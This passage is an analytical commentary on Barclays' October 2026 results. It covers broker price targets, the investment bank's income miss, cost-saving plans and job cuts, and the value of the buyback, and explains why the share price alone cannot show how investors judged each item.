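The rule of thumb above helps to explain why one quarter made so little difference to these targets. With a required return of 10% and a lasting RoTE of 14%, Barclays would be worth 1.4 times its tangible equity, or 592p a share, almost exactly UBS's target. UBS may well have calculated its figure differently, but any target near 600p seems to require returns close to those Barclays is targeting for 2028. Brokers and the market therefore differ mostly over whether the bank can reach and sustain those returns.

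Two unchanged recommendations are weak evidence of approval. Brokers rate far more shares "Buy" than "Sell", and analysts who write on the day of the results often have not finished updating the forecasts behind their targets. InTickers also rates the shares a buy, but its target of $25.60, or about 478p, is far lower than either broker's.

### The income shortfall

Berenberg's comment on the quarter opened with lower-than-expected income, according to *BERENBERG stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026). Early coverage also emphasised weak income. Onvista put the Investment Bank's disappointing income in its headline and said the division was being watched especially closely.

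Venkatakrishnan was more positive, saying that strong equities trading had offset a difficult market for FICC, Ingham reported. That is true compared with the previous year but not compared with the forecasts, which share prices already reflect.

Whether the miss continues matters more than its size. On its own, a £120m shortfall in pre-tax profit is a little over 1% of what Barclays is likely to earn in 2026. It would lower the 12.5% RoTE that analysts expected for the year to about 12.3%, still above the bank's target.

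The full-year income forecast of about £31.5bn leaves less room for a shortfall. If the Investment Bank's first-half income of £8bn was 48.4% of the group's, the group earned about £16.5bn in that period. Adding the third quarter brings the total to £23.9bn, so Barclays needs about £7.6bn in the fourth quarter, 3% more than in the third. That looks achievable, but trading often slows towards the end of the year, and another miss like October's would leave the bank short of its forecast.

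### The 2027 cost forecast

An analyst's model of a bank usually includes a line for total costs but not one for gross efficiency savings. The £1.1bn therefore changes a profit forecast only if it leads the analyst to revise total costs. An analyst who already expected costs of £18.4bn in 2027 could fully believe the savings figure and leave the forecast unchanged.

Many analysts probably already expected costs close to the £18.4bn that Barclays forecast in October. The bank's earlier guidance, combined with the income forecast it raised in July, implied total costs of £18.0bn to £18.6bn in both 2026 and 2027, and the October figure is in the upper half of that range. It would have slightly disappointed analysts who had trusted the bank to hit a cost-to-income ratio of 57%, but been mildly good news for those who had assumed that costs would keep rising.

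### The buyback

For shareholders, the new buyback probably did not make up for Barclays' income miss. The bank had announced buybacks of £500m in April and £1bn in July, so investors had good reason to expect another in October. In its headline, *Barclays manque ses revenus mais lance un nouveau rachat d'actions*, BFM Bourse presented the buyback as if it offset the miss.

Analysts also expected Barclays to have spare capital. They forecast a 2026 CET1 ratio of 14.2%, according to 杨, above the bank's own range of 13% to 14%. On risk-weighted assets of about £365bn, the 0.2 percentage points above that range are worth about £0.7bn. A larger buyback, or none at all, would have been a surprise.

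At 406p a share, £500m buys about 123 million shares, or 0.9% of the total. Because the bank has £500m less afterwards, the remaining shareholders gain only if it pays less than the shares are worth. If they are worth UBS's 590p, the gain is about £227m, or less than 2p for each remaining share.

Repeated buybacks have a larger effect, however. Alliance News reported that in the first quarter of 2026 profit for shareholders rose 3.8% while earnings per share rose 8.5%. These figures imply that the number of shares had fallen by about 4% in a year, so more than half of the growth in earnings per share came from having fewer shares.

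Barclays has a good case for buying back its shares at 406p. Analysts' RoTE forecast implies a 2026 profit of about £7.1bn, or 52p a share, so each £100 spent on buybacks at that price buys about £13 of annual profit. Few of the bank's other investments are likely to do much better with so little risk of failure. At 590p, the same £100 would buy less than £9 of annual profit, and lending or technology would look more attractive.

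### Whether the savings are believable

Barclays' record makes its promise of faster savings more credible. A year before the October 2026 results, Edison Group told investors that the bank's improved guidance reflected both a stronger outlook for stable income and savings that were ahead of schedule. In October 2026 Barclays again promised faster savings but only confirmed its targets, so analysts had less reason to raise their profit forecasts.

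The two big uncertainties for shareholders are how much of the savings Barclays will spend again and how long the savings will last. According to EconoTimes, Cross and Venkatakrishnan partly addressed both on the results call. The bank's forecasts imply that other spending will absorb most of the 2027 savings, but they do not separate unavoidable inflation from investment, which the bank could cut. Analysts need that split to work out what the savings are worth.

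Venkatakrishnan's emphasis on systems over AI is fairly reassuring about how long the savings will last, because a bank that has switched off a duplicate system rarely switches it back on. Savings that depend on fewer people doing the same work are less secure, because managers can hire again when service suffers. If Barclays refilled 1,000 of the 5,000 posts at an average cost of £105,000, it would spend £105m a year, about as much as the forecast fall in total costs.

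AJ Bell's Mould has doubts about AI and Quilter Cheviot's Howlett is confident in technology spending, but neither view is a reason to change a 2027 forecast much. Even if Mould is right, Barclays could still save £1.1bn, because much of the programme consists of older kinds of cost-cutting.

### Why the share price is not a verdict on the job cuts

Barclays reported its profit and income, announced a buyback and job cuts, and confirmed its targets on the same day, so any move in its share price reflects investors' views of all of these, along with whatever else was happening in the market.

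Early coverage focused more on the results than on the job cuts. Onvista's report covers income, profit, loan losses, the buyback and the targets without mentioning job cuts. Norman's results article probably first had a headline about profit missing forecasts because the Investment Bank came up short, since a phrase about that is still in its web address. He published it at 7.28am in London, before the stock market opened, and last updated it at 8.46am under a headline about 5,000 jobs.

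Barclays also announced a £500m buyback with its April results. Its pre-tax profit of £2.81bn was just below the £2.83bn consensus and its income slightly beat the forecast, but the shares fell 3.0%. A similar fall in October, or a small rise, could therefore be explained without the job cuts.

A rough calculation shows how much each item could be worth. It assumes that there are 13.6 billion shares priced at 406p, that any change in profit is taxed at 25%, and that investors value a lasting change at 7.8 times its yearly effect on profit, the multiple at which the shares trade.

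| News | Effect on the share price |
|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit £120m below forecast, once | −0.7p |
| Income £250m below forecast in every future quarter | −43p |
| Total costs permanently £0.1bn a year lower than expected | +4p |
| An extra £0.4bn a year of lasting savings, with none of it spent | +17p |
| One more percentage point of tax on all profit | −6p |

The table's savings row overstates the benefit, because Barclays plans to spend most of what it saves. Even if the savings are counted in full, investors' expectations for trading income could easily outweigh them.

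The share price alone can't show whether investors welcomed the job cuts. Suppose the shares fell by 3%, or about 12p. Investors may have ignored the savings and expected a little over a quarter of the income shortfall to last. The same 12p fall would result if they welcomed the savings, adding 17p, but expected two-thirds of the shortfall to last, taking off 29p.

Taxes and rivals' results make Barclays' later share prices even harder to interpret. The expected rise in bank taxes had been in the news for a week before the results, according to Ingham, and trade unions and campaigners were calling for a windfall tax. The other large British banks were due to report around the same time, so by early November Barclays' share price would reflect their results and a new tax policy as well as its own plans.

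### What would separate the effects

Comparing Barclays' share price with those of other banks would help separate the effect of its own news from that of wider events. Barclays was the first of the big British banks to report, so a fall on 22 October that Lloyds and NatWest did not share would point to its own news rather than to tax or interest rates. The comparison would still not separate the effects of the bank's income, costs and buyback.

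Share prices during the day might help a little more in showing what investors reacted to. The results came out before the market opened and the call followed, so a sharp move just as Cross discussed costs would suggest that investors cared about costs. This test works only for information that was new on the call, and the job cuts were already in the published presentation.

The best evidence of the response is how analysts' forecasts changed from before the results to a few weeks after. These forecasts treat income and costs separately, so the change would give a much clearer picture than the share price.

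| Change in consensus for 2027 | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Total costs down, income unchanged | Analysts believe in the savings and had expected less |
| Total costs unchanged, income down | The trading miss mattered, and the savings were already in the forecasts |
| Total costs unchanged, income up | Analysts expect the reinvested savings to produce growth |
| Both down | Analysts expect less business, and lower costs because of it |

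The 2027 cost forecasts may not fully reflect what analysts think. Once a bank has published a figure, most analysts move close to it, even if they have doubts, because few want to be far from the company's guidance without a strong reason. The 2028 forecasts should be more revealing, because Barclays has said only that costs that year should be broadly stable, which leaves analysts more room for their own judgement. If they expect £18.4bn in 2027 and £18.9bn in 2028, they accept the bank's 2027 guidance but doubt that Barclays can hold costs down for long.
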